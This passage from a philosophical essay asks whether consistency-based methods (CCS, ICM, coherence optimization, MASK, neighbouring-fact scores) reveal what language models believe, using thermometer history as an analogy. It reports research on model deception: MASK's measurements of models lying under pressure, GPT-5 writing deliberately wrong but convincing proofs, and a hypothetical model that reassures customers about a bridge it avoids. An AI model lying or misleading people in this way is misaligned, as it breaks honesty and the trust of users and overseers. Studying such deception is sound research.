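| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann trained the probes on the plain versions of the test sentences and on labeled negations from the other topic. If the probes had found truth, they should have done much better.

Accuracy below 50% suggests that the probes learned a feature that matches truth in affirmative sentences but falsehood in negated ones. Schouten and Bloem found a candidate for this feature in a related model. In sentences about which country a city is in, one direction separated true sentences from false ones, and another reflected whether the sentence would be true without its "not". A probe that relied partly on the second direction would tend to classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also warns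 that probes can learn features that merely correlate with truth, and shows that whether a statement is negated can be one such feature.

The CCS probes failed in a different way, by mostly learning to detect the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann trained them on pairs made of a plain sentence and its negation. The probes' accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score, yet their loss was as low as 0.003. In the model's last layer, their average output was 0.97 for plain sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, although only about half of each were true.

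Normalization should have prevented this, and it probably would have made this harder with a purely linear probe, because both groups would then have the same average weighted sum. The probes behind these figures were more flexible, although Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes from several other versions. They expect that better normalization could hide the grammatical difference but do not think it would solve the underlying problem.

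They argue that even perfect obedience to the probability axioms would not single out truth. For any claim, the probability that it is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, equals 1. A probe that uses this property has to apply it to one text in a pair and its opposite to the other, as in the construction by Farquhar and colleagues. If the probe applied "true and commonly believed" to both texts, an obscure truth would get a low output in both, and the loss would be high. A probe for a consistent person's beliefs could apply the same property to both texts, because someone who accepts a claim already rejects its negation. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent what many different people and groups believe, since this helps to predict what they write. Such representations could meet much stricter tests of consistency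 than the one in CCS.

### Have later versions done better?

One response is to remove distractors before the search starts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the activations into groups and normalizing each group separately. If the "Banana" texts and the "Shed" texts formed separate groups, this would remove much of what distinguishes them. The method improved accuracy in several settings, but it doesn't change the loss. Once the most prominent distractor is gone, the next most prominent feature may still not be what the model knows.

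Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, check consistency between claims as well. Their method, Polarity-Aware CCS, pairs a safe claim with a harmful one that conflicts with it, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". They add "Yes" and "No" to each, train a probe with the usual CCS loss, and then calculate two scores from its four outputs. One of these, the contradiction index, estimates how likely the model is to accept both claims or reject both. If the outputs for "Yes" are 0.92 for the safe claim and 0.11 for the harmful one, and those for "No" are 0.08 and 0.89, the index is

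0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89 ≈ 0.17.

If the outputs for "Yes" were 0.85 and 0.88, and the outputs for "No" were 0.15 and 0.12, the score would be about 0.77. The other score, polar consistency, compares accepting one claim with rejecting the other.

Sadiekh and colleagues applied this to 16 models. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which changed the two scores by about 0.3 each in the larger models. In those models, switching between pairs that used "not" and pairs that also included rewordings changed the scores by less than 0.1. The probes were therefore responding to negation and not just to the form of the sentences.

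But the theorem still applies to this method, because it trains the probe with the same loss, so the same arbitrary probes are still optimal. The two scores do rule out some of them. A probe that tracked whether a claim mentions an animal would fail, because a claim and its denial mention the same animals. But suppose we tossed a coin to pick one claim from each pair. A probe that accepted the claims we picked and rejected the others would score 0 on both the contradiction index and polar consistency, which is ideal. A probe that tracked whether a claim is offensive, and not whether it is false, would also pass. Sadiekh and colleagues say, though, that they wanted to evaluate how stable such probes are, not to make them more accurate.

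The practical results have not improved much either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several other methods on the Llama 3.1 models. Some of these methods label many examples together, so they can use more of the relations between claims than CCS does. The tests included math solutions with distractors, such as extra punctuation or a character who agrees with one solution, training data in which nearly all the examples were correct, and a mixture of math solutions and political opinions, where a good method should be unsure about the opinions. No method did reliably well on any of these problems. Combining the predictions of several probes, or adding labeled examples from an easier task, helped only partly.

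### What else would an interpreter ask for?

The CCS loss can be zero for every attribution that gives the model a definite, consistent view on each claim, so requiring consistency between a claim and its negation rules out only having no view or a contradictory one. Consistency in the probe's outputs is also weaker evidence about the model than it seems, because training adjusts the probe until its outputs are consistent. The model might use none of the information the probe extracts. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to predicting stock prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not his beliefs, and he does not use them when he buys stocks.

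The same kind of consistency helped Ines translate "mu", but she couldn't use it to find out whether "sel tavi" was about rain. For that, she had to look at the weather and at what Tomo did. Lewis's interpreter would also ask what evidence Karl had and whether his beliefs gave him good reasons for what he did, but CCS uses none of these kinds of information.

An interpreter who considered the model's other behaviour could easily dismiss the banana probe, because none of that behaviour would make more sense if the model believed that reviews ending in "Banana" were positive. Alice's opinions are harder to dismiss, because they could be consistent, respond to evidence and explain many of the model's answers while it plays her part. To tell them apart from any beliefs of the model's own, an interpreter would have to see what the model does in other situations, such as recommending a film to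 someone who has never heard of Alice.

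## Does the most coherent set of answers show what a model believes?

CCS compares a claim only with its negation, whereas an interpreter like Ines asks how each belief fits with all the others. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) applies something like this wider test with an algorithm called internal coherence maximization (ICM). Given a list of claims, ICM searches for the true-or-false labels that the model can best predict from one another. It uses the model's predictions, not its activations, and nobody has to supply a correct answer.

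### How internal coherence maximization works

ICM uses a pretrained model that has not been trained as an assistant. When a prompt lists several claims labeled "True" or "False" and ends with an unlabeled claim, the model gives each label a probability of coming next. The labels already in the prompt affect these probabilities.

To score a set of labels, ICM takes each claim in turn, puts all the other claims and their labels in the prompt, and records the probability that the model gives to the chosen label. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the set's mutual predictability, P. The total score is

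U = αP − I,

where I is the number of contradictions among the labels and α is a weight, which Wen and colleagues initially set to 50. Programmers decide in advance what counts as a contradiction, such as labeling two different answers to a math problem "True". Without the second term, ICM could get a high score by labeling everything "True", since a model that has just read a long run of "True" will confidently predict another.

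A list of 1,000 claims has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, so nobody could score them all. ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label the model finds more probable, given the existing labels. The claim may already have a label, which lets ICM correct earlier mistakes.
3. Repair any contradictions. For each contradictory pair, list the consistent ways of labeling it and choose the one with the highest score.
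4. Keep the new set if its score is higher than the old one's. If its score is lower, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2.

ICM repairs inconsistencies between labels before it compares scores because a correct new label may contradict several earlier mistakes. If it compared scores first, it might reject the new label and keep the mistakes.

### Four claims by hand

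Suppose we have two pairs of opposite claims, and exactly one claim in each pair must be true. The table shows two consistent ways to label the four claims. The probabilities are invented, and each is the probability the model gives to that label when the prompt contains the other three claims with their labels.

| Claim | Ordinary label | Probability | Reversed label | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
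| Steel is stronger than cardboard. | True | 0.95 | False | 0.7 |
| Cardboard is stronger than steel. | False | 0.9 | True | 0.6 |
| A truck is heavier than a bicycle. | True | 0.95 | False | 0.7 |
| A bicycle is heavier than a truck. | False | 0.9 | True | 0.6 |

The natural logarithms of the probabilities add up to about −0.31 for the ordinary labels and −1.74 for the reversed ones. Neither set contains a contradiction, so with α = 50 the ordinary labels score higher, at about −15.7 compared with −86.7.

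Suppose we label all four claims "True", and the model gives each of these labels a probability of 0.95. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to about −0.21, which contributes −10.3 to the score. There are two contradictory pairs, and the formula counts each pair twice, so we subtract 4 and get −14.3, which is better than the score for the ordinary labels. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions in practice, so they added the repair step.

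### How well does it work?

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on ICM's labels and compared them with models fine-tuned on labels from other sources. The table shows accuracy on new examples, with CCS for comparison.

| Task | ICM's labels | Other labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
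| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |

In another test, people and models had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people were right about 60% of the time, while a model that used ICM's labels was right about 80% of the time, as often as one that used correct labels. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it did as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on math and coding.

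Two other results suggest that ICM's labels reflect something about the model. Wen and colleagues made another set of labels that was just as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors, and models did worse with it. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. They also found that starting the search from labels that were all wrong reduced accuracy only moderately.

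ICM can find only concepts that are "salient" to the model, that is, concepts it readily connects with the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the prompt revealed this preference.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, give reasons to be more cautious about the main results. The 90.9% in the table is probably too high, because the consistency rule for that task relied on the correct labels. It required two answers to the same question to get the same label if both were in fact true or both false. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. Under this rule, a model that can see that London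 is wrong also labels Rome and Moscow correctly.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that a much simpler method did nearly as well. They used bootstrapping, which feeds the model's predictions into the next prompt as examples, and removed contradictions after each round. This closed 83–100% of the performance gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correct ones. Even examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap. When they ran ICM on the helpfulness task, with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. So it is unclear how much of ICM's success comes from maximizing coherence, although bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly.

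### How close is this to charity?

In both charity and ICM, we judge a verdict by how well it fits with all the others, and we can give up an early verdict when later ones count against it. But Ines uses her own logic and her own view of the weather to decide which beliefs make sense for Tomo, whereas in ICM the standard comes from the model being interpreted. This could help when the model picks up connections that its users miss, as it may have done with the blog posts. But if the model has an odd sense of which claims go together, ICM will tend to choose odd labels, with no outside interpreter to object to them.

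Like CCS, ICM doesn't use the model's actions, so it would give the same labels whether or not the trucking company's model sent trucks across the bridge. The model's evidence affects ICM's labels only to the extent that training has shaped the model's predictions, and the method doesn't compare the labels with the truth.

It also matters that ICM uses a pretrained model, which predicts what some writer would put next. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that such a model's states are beliefs. Even if they are, the model's predictions about which labels go together may reflect what it expects of the labeler rather than what it believes.

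### Why might coherent answers be true?

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as a sum of log probabilities. With the questions in any order, they add the log probability the model gives to the first answer, to the second given the first, to the third given the first two, and so on. If the order makes no difference, which is only approximately true of language models, the sum is the log probability the model gives to the whole set.

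ICM differs slightly because it predicts each label from all the others, not only from earlier ones. Suppose a model is 99% sure that the labels for our four claims will all be ordinary, and thinks there is a 1% chance that they will all be reversed. Once it has seen three labels, it is certain of the fourth either way, so both sets have perfect mutual predictability. But their coherence differs greatly, since log₂ 0.99 is about −0.01 and log₂ 0.01 is about −6.64. Some philosophers have had a similar worry about reflective equilibrium, the state we reach by adjusting our principles and our judgments about cases until they agree. They think it is circular to let every belief support every other.

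Coherence, with its sign reversed, is the number of bits we would need to describe the answers to someone who had the same model. The most coherent set is therefore the most compressible one. This resembles Dennett's test for a real pattern, except that the model's expectations determine the description's length.

Qiu and colleagues use this idea to guarantee a minimum accuracy. Suppose we know the correct answers to N randomly chosen questions, and we pick a set of answers to all the questions by rewarding agreement with the known answers and penalizing long descriptions. If the fully correct set takes B bits to describe, then with probability 1 − δ our accuracy will be at least

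1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ))/N), where G = 2B + log₂ e.

With 10,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, this guarantees about 80% accuracy if the truth takes 100 bits to describe, but only about 37% if it takes 1,000. The truth takes fewer bits when the model assigns it a higher probability, so the guarantee is better. In a related theorem, Qiu and colleagues prove that the best guarantee comes from the model closest to the process that generates the correct answers. They think a pretrained model is the closest we have.

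Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns only a guaranteed minimum in the worst case, so another method could do better in typical cases, and that they have not compared coherence with its rivals experimentally. The guarantee is also uninformative when N, the number of known answers, is 0, as it is for ICM. They conjecture that pretraining has in effect already supplied known answers.

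The most coherent set may not contain the most correct answers. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one. The other 70% divide equally among four combinations, one of which is mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer because it has a probability of 0.3, compared with 0.175 for each of the others. But 35% of people use mustard on burgers and 35% use ketchup on fries, so guessing those would get more individual answers right on average.

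### Coherent but false

A conspiracy theory can be very coherent, so a search for the most coherent answers might find one instead of the truth. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining has taught the model a great deal about the world, so most coherent falsehoods conflict with something it has learned and get a low score. They expect models that reason better to detect more of these conflicts, but they accept that it is an open question whether this is enough to single out one best set of answers.

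One of their experiments gives the reply some support. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, assessed GPT-5's solutions to hard math problems, some of which GPT-5 had deliberately made wrong but convincing. The small model gave higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it assessed each one separately. The honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how much more probable related solutions became when taken together. Qiu and colleagues conclude that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. That conclusion is much stronger than the experiment supports, and they acknowledge that the method might not detect deception that arose in other ways.

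The reply works only if pretraining makes the truth more probable than any coherent alternative. But pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, so this should hold only where people mostly write the truth, or where the model can work out the truth from what they write. If nearly every web page about the Harrow Mill bridge repeats an old weight limit, labels that treat the old limit as correct will fit well with everything else the model has learned.

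Even an unpopular theory can win if its followers are predictable enough. Suppose the model expects the labels to come from one person, who has a 99% chance of being ordinary and a 1% chance of being a conspiracy theorist. An ordinary person gives the verdict we would expect of her 95% of the time, while the theorist, who is more dogmatic, does so 99% of the time. The probabilities of their typical labels for n claims are then roughly

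0.99 × 0.95ⁿ for the ordinary person and 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ for the theorist.

For 10 claims, the ordinary labels are about 65 times as probable as the theorist's, but for 200 claims, the theorist's are almost 40 times as probable as the ordinary ones. Qiu and colleagues similarly warn that searching over too many questions can overwhelm what the model learned in training. Pushing coherence too far may also have hurt accuracy in their experiment with a small Llama model and grade-school math problems. Accuracy rose from about 25% to about 36% by the end, but the best round in each run averaged about 46%.

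A coherent set of false answers may still be what a model believes, since Lewis's principle of charity allows for beliefs that are false because the evidence is out of date. Finding the theorist's labels is a bigger problem, because a model could predict them without accepting them, just as a novelist can say what her characters think.

### Politics, toxicity and a professor's opinion

A search for the most coherent labels could also pick out the wrong property, as CCS often did. Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM, which takes a lot of compute, but they tested bootstrapping along with CCS and other probes.

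In one test, the prompt mentioned a professor's answer to a math problem, chosen at random to match either the correct or the incorrect solution. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and unusual verb tenses by less than 2.

Another test used political statements that journalists had checked for accuracy. A statement's accuracy was uncorrelated with whether it was left-wing. The prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but almost every method, including bootstrapping, produced labels that agreed more closely with political leaning than with accuracy. Canavan and colleagues also asked whether comments on news sites were sexually explicit. Most methods produced labels that matched the comments' toxicity at least as well as their explicitness, but bootstrapping's labels matched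 explicitness better.

On the mixture of math solutions and political opinions, every method was about as confident about the opinions as about the math, or nearly so. In a shorter account of the same tests, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. We would expect these labels if the model had liberal beliefs, but also if it were predicting the verdicts of a liberal writer, so the labels alone don't show which it was doing. Canavan and colleagues worry that people will use these methods where nobody can check the answers, and that mistakes will go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

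Their remedies worked only in some cases. One way of combining probes avoided the political mistake but failed on the news comments. A probe trained only on an easier task, judging whether one number is larger than another, did surprisingly well at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. It scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model (0.5 is chance), while no other method scored above 0.75 when at least 99% of the commands available for training were safe. With the smaller Llama model, the same probe scored only 0.67.

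## Does a consistency test define belief or detect it?

So far we have treated CCS and ICM as detectors that can miss what a model believes. An interpretationist might think that they can't miss, and argue as follows:

1. A model has whatever beliefs the best attribution assigns to it.
2. The best attribution is the most coherent one.
3. The method finds the most coherent attribution.
4. Therefore, the model has whatever beliefs the method's output assigns to it.

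If this argument worked, a consistency test would define a model's beliefs, and nobody could object that the test had got them wrong.

### Where the argument fails

A representationalist would deny that the best attribution settles what a model believes. But interpretationists should reject the argument too, because coherence alone does not make an attribution the best one. Suppose we say the trucking company's model believes that every bridge in the county is made of glass, that glass is stronger than steel, and that engineers keep this secret. These beliefs fit together, but nothing in the model's training text would have led it to them, and they would not help explain its routes. So Lewis's principles of charity and rationalization would rule them out.

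A defender could use "coherent" more broadly, so that the most coherent attribution must also fit the model's evidence and actions. This makes it much more plausible that the best attribution is the most coherent one, but CCS and ICM no longer find that attribution, because neither checks for this fit. The argument seems to work only if "coherent" has the broad sense when we describe the best attribution and the narrow sense when we describe the method.

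Two runs of one method can also contradict each other. CCS gives the same loss to a probe and to its exact reverse, so the engineers could get the answer that the bridge is strong enough from one run and that it is too weak from the next. If the output defined the model's beliefs, those beliefs could change between runs without any change to the model.

Someone who thinks the test defines belief might say that only the run with the best score counts. This doesn't help with CCS, because the two probes have the same score. It may help with ICM, where different runs usually end with different scores. But the model's beliefs would then be the labels that a perfect search would find. Any actual search could miss them, so ICM would detect beliefs rather than define them.

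### Three views of what the test does

The physicist Percy Bridgman had a practical reason to ask what measurements mean, because he created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and the existing gauges broke down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that he proposed in 1927 that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Length, for example, is just what we find when we measure with a ruler, on this view.

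On an operational view of belief, a model's belief is, for scientific purposes, whatever a stated procedure measures. The best reason for this view is that other people can repeat the procedure. Two laboratories may never agree on whether a model really believes a bridge will hold, but they can ask it the same questions and compare the answers. Similarly, the psychologist Edward Tolman treated hunger in rats as the time since their last feeding. He didn't deny that hunger was a feeling, but he needed something he could control in an experiment.

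Donald Gillies pointed out that if a procedure defines a concept, the procedure is automatically a valid measure of it. On this view, a probe that detected the word "Banana" would perfectly measure a model's beliefs about film reviews if we had chosen it as the defining procedure. Bridgman held that different operations strictly define different concepts, so length by ruler and length by light signal are two things, even if it is convenient to use one name when the results agree. By the same reasoning, the credence a model states and the credence its bets imply would be different quantities, and the model would not be at fault if they differed. Carl Hempel objected that this would multiply concepts endlessly, when science aims at a simple and unified account. Bridgman later admitted that his statement went too far when taken out of context.

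Realists about belief think a model's belief is a state that exists independently of our procedures for measuring it, so any procedure can be wrong about it. Their best argument is that such a state explains both why the procedures agree and why they sometimes disagree. If a model's statements, bets and choices of route all fit a credence of 0.8 that the bridge will hold, it is natural to suppose that one state causes all three. If only the bets don't fit, something may have interfered with them. But realists must explain how to identify this state without relying on the procedures we are checking.

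Interpretationists can also say that a test is wrong without appealing to a hidden state. An election result is just the total of the votes, yet a poll of 1,000 voters can get it wrong. Similarly, an interpretationist can hold that a model's beliefs depend on everything it would say and do, and on the evidence it has, while any one test samples only a little of this. This view explains why consistency matters but isn't decisive. Its main weakness is that nobody can ever collect all the relevant facts, and even those facts might fit two interpretations equally well.

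Suppose the model answers all two hundred wordings of the question by saying that the bridge is strong enough, but always sends twenty-ton trucks the long way round. An operationalist would report two results from two procedures. A realist would look for the state that produced the routes and ask whether it also produced the answers. An interpretationist would look for the attribution that makes the best sense of both, which might be that the model believes the bridge is weak and wants to reassure customers. The realist and the interpretationist would probably agree about most such cases, but they would disagree if the state inside the model did not match the attribution that best fitted everything the model would do.

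The operational view is right that researchers should state exactly what they did. But it seems wrong as an account of belief, because under it we could not say that the model's answers were misleading.

### How thermometers improved

The history of the thermometer shows how a measure can help fix a concept and still be open to correction. Early thermometers contained mercury, alcohol or air. Their makers could mark the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the scale between them into equal parts, but the three kinds gave different readings between those points because the fluids expand differently. Finding out which was right required knowing the true temperature, and that seemed to require a thermometer.

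NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book about temperature describe one attempt to get out of this circle, which is to mix equal amounts of water at 0°C and 100°C and see which thermometer reads 50°C. But this works only if water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, and we would need a thermometer to check that. Ernst Mach concluded that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until we choose one as the standard (Tal 2013, *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*).

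In results published in 1847, Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. A situation can have only one temperature, so if thermometers of one type give different readings for it, they cannot all be right. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), this showed that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals but did not prove that it was correct.

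Measurements can agree closely and still be wrong. In 1837, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current across a junction of two metals. According to further NYU notes, he got −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of this. The accepted figure is about −38.8°C, so all seven instruments were wrong by more than a degree.

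William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used thermodynamics to define temperature without relying on any particular fluid. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports that he and James Joule found that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with the new scale for practical purposes. Scientists could keep using a mercury thermometer if they had compared it with an air thermometer.

Chang calls this kind of progress "epistemic iteration". Each new standard starts from the old one and then corrects it. People must have judged the first thermometers partly by whether they rose when things felt hotter, but we now trust the thermometer over touch when a metal railing feels colder than the wooden bench beside it.

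Researchers could treat belief the same way, starting from our ordinary judgments about who believes what and using consistency to rule out bad instruments. CCS has failed a test like Regnault's, because probes that differed only in their random starting points did not all track the same feature of the film reviews.

We have reason to doubt that this will go as well for belief as it did for temperature. Regnault's thermometers could easily have disagreed, whereas CCS trains its probes to be consistent. We also have no theory that could do for belief what thermodynamics did for temperature. Decision theory comes closest, but it describes how a coherent agent's credences relate to her choices and does not identify which numbers inside a model are credences. Tal raises a similar problem about well-being questionnaires, and doubts that gradual refinement can solve it as it did for physical quantities.

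### When a benchmark has to decide what a model believes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 30 models would lie under pressure. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise, so the researchers needed a way to decide what each model believed. They defined a model's belief as its answer to a factual question under no direct pressure to deceive, provided that the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions.

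In most examples, Ren and colleagues give the model a prompt with an incentive to misstate some fact, and ask about the same fact three times in neutral prompts. If the claim is simply true or false, they ask two further questions about related details. Another language model classifies each answer by which version of the claim it supports. If the answers conflict, or the model answers that it does not know, they record "no belief" and do not count its statement under pressure as a lie.

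This rule can give different verdicts about the same model. Suppose the trucking company's model has an 85% chance of giving an answer that implies the bridge is strong enough, and that the five answers are independent. The chance that all five agree is

0.85⁵ + 0.15⁵ ≈ 0.44.

In 44% of tests, the model would almost always count as believing that the bridge was strong enough, and in the other 56% it would have no belief about it.

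The rule also affects how honest a model seems, because the honesty score is the proportion of examples in which the model does not lie. The very small Llama 3.2 1B lied in 13.1% of examples and was explicitly honest in 13.9%. In the rest, it was evasive or had no belief. GPT-4o lied more often (44.5%) but was also explicitly honest more often (21.8%). Across 27 models, those that took more computing power to train tended to have lower honesty scores, with a rank correlation of about −0.60. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples in which a model had no belief, the correlation weakened. On a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts, the correlation disappeared.

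Ren and colleagues present their rule as a way of making belief measurable, but they also say the neutral questions reveal a model's actual belief. They checked their verdicts too, which would be unnecessary if the rule simply defined belief. They asked GPT-4o, once it was no longer under pressure, whether what it had said was true, and its replies agreed with their classification in 83.6% of the cases they had labeled honest or lying.

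The MASK procedure, however, checks what a model says under pressure against the same model's answers to neutral questions. Suppose a company has trained its model to tell everyone that a bridge is strong, with or without pressure, yet the model routes heavy trucks around it. MASK would classify the model as honest. But Ren and colleagues illustrate belief with a model that believes Paris is the capital of France and uses this when it gives directions. By that standard, the routes are evidence that the model is lying. We should therefore treat the neutral questions as a way to detect belief rather than define it, and they work only if the model has no reason to mislead a neutral questioner.

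### Neighboring facts

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, argue that asking the same question repeatedly is a poor test of belief. They found 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B answered correctly all 30 times. When they added misleading material to the prompt, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other agents in the conversation agreed on Palis.

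They propose asking about neighboring facts as well, such as other details of Viana's career. If p is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the corresponding figures for m neighboring questions, the score is

p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

A model that is always right on the main question and right 90%, 90%, 80% and 10% of the time on four neighboring questions scores about 0.50. If the last figure were 90%, it would score about 0.87.

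Xu and colleagues suppose that, for any fact, a model is in one of two states. In the structured state, which they interpret as robust belief, it answers neighboring questions coherently. In the unstructured state, it has only memorized isolated facts. They argue from Bayes' theorem that consistency across neighbors is "mathematically equivalent" to the probability of the structured state. Suppose a model is asked eight neighboring questions. In the structured state it almost always gets them all right, and in the unstructured state it gets each right 30% of the time. Eight correct answers are then about 15,000 times as likely in the structured state as in the unstructured one.

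But this result depends on what Xu and colleagues assume about the two states. If the facts are so famous that a model could memorize each one separately and get it right 95% of the time, eight correct answers are only about 1.5 times as likely in the structured state as in the other. Bayes' theorem also cannot show that the structured state is belief, because calling it belief is Xu and colleagues' interpretation. In their discussion of limitations, they more cautiously call the score an "operational proxy" for the robustness of belief.

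The score also rewards correct answers, not just consistent ones. If the model's training text predates a flood that destroyed a bridge, the model might consistently say that the bridge is open, that trucks use it and that it carries the main road. The model would score 0, although Lewis's principle of charity would credit it with all three beliefs.

The experiments support the score better than the derivation does. Xu and colleagues used misleading prompts to test four models on questions they had answered perfectly. When other agents misled a reasoning version of Qwen3, its accuracy fell by 11.3% on the 35% of questions with the highest scores and by 22.6% on the 35% with the lowest. The other three models showed the same pattern. The score therefore predicts resistance to misleading prompts, which is not part of its formula.

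A model that gives way may still have had a real belief. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that claimed to offer new evidence, because these might change what the model believed. Some of Xu and colleagues' prompts do claim to offer it, for instance by attributing a false claim to an academic paper. Someone who firmly believed that Viana held the post might reasonably change her mind if a good source said otherwise.

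### Four requirements together

Herrmann and Levinstein do not rely on any single test. They ask when we should count a representation inside a model as belief-like, and propose four requirements:

- Accuracy: the representation should mostly be right about settled questions on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it should roughly obey logic and the probability axioms, give the same verdict on reworded claims, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
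- Uniformity: the same way of reading it should work for cities, numbers and every other subject.
- Use: the model should use it, in the way a believer uses beliefs, to decide what to output.

A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them overall, the more helpful it is to call it belief-like.

Combining requirements seems better than relying on consistency alone, because one requirement can rule out a probe that another would allow. The probe that tracked "Banana" could be perfectly consistent, but it would be wrong about half the reviews. An accurate and consistent probe might still read information that the model never uses, as with the uncle who is always wrong about stocks. Researchers can test for this by altering the representation and seeing whether the model's output changes.

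The four requirements differ in whether they measure belief or stipulate what counts as belief. Coherence and use come from philosophers' theories of human belief, and a model could fail to meet them however we described it.

Accuracy works more like the fixed points used to calibrate a thermometer. Once we have a representation that is right about settled questions, we can use it to look for the model's views on unsettled ones, including its mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that it might be more appealing philosophically to require only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence, which is closer to Lewis's version of charity. They prefer accuracy because it is easier to test and does more to explain why models succeed. But a model deliberately trained on falsehoods could have beliefs that are reasonable given its evidence and still fail the accuracy test. Herrmann and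 Levinstein accept that a test of reasonableness might be better for models with specially selected training data.

Uniformity is the clearest case of stipulation. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, one that makes a representation useful to us. They cite evidence that one model represented the truth of positive and negative sentences about cities in different directions. A new probe that could read both would make the representation more uniform by their standard, without any change to the model. It would be strange to say that the model had come closer to having beliefs because our probes had improved.

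They can reply that they are only saying when it is fruitful to describe a representation as belief-like. They accept that a model that tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but they think it would probably not be very useful to attribute beliefs to a model with no representation that met their requirements. An interpretationist should disagree if the model's statements, decisions and routes fitted together as a believer's would. Attributing beliefs would then help us predict what the model did, even if no single probe could read them.

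## Does training a model to be consistent create its beliefs?

A test like MASK doesn't change a model's weights, but training does. If developers train a model until its answers agree with one another, we have to ask whether it already had the beliefs it ends up with.

Suppose the trucking company's engineers work out the model's credences in three claims:

- The county strengthened the Harrow Mill bridge last year: 0.7.
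- If the county strengthened the bridge, the bridge can carry a twenty-ton truck: 0.8.
- The bridge cannot carry a twenty-ton truck: 0.6.

Let p be the claim that the county strengthened the bridge and q the claim that the bridge can carry the truck, and let "if p then q" be false only when p is true and q is false. Since q follows from p and the conditional together, q can be false only if at least one of them is false. The model's credence is 0.3 that p is false and 0.2 that the conditional is false, so its credence that q is false should be at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, but it is 0.6.

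The engineers can remove the clash by lowering any one of the three numbers by 0.1.

| Repair | p | If p then q | Not-q | Credence that the bridge will hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt the county's work | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Doubt that the work was enough | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Doubt that the bridge is too weak | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These changes are equally small, so size gives no reason to prefer one. If we measure size by the sum of squared changes, lowering all three numbers by a thirtieth is a smaller change still. It also brings the model closer to the truth whatever the facts are, by Joyce's theorem, whereas lowering p alone would take the model further away if the county did the work. But a repair can bring a model closer to the truth without matching what it believed.

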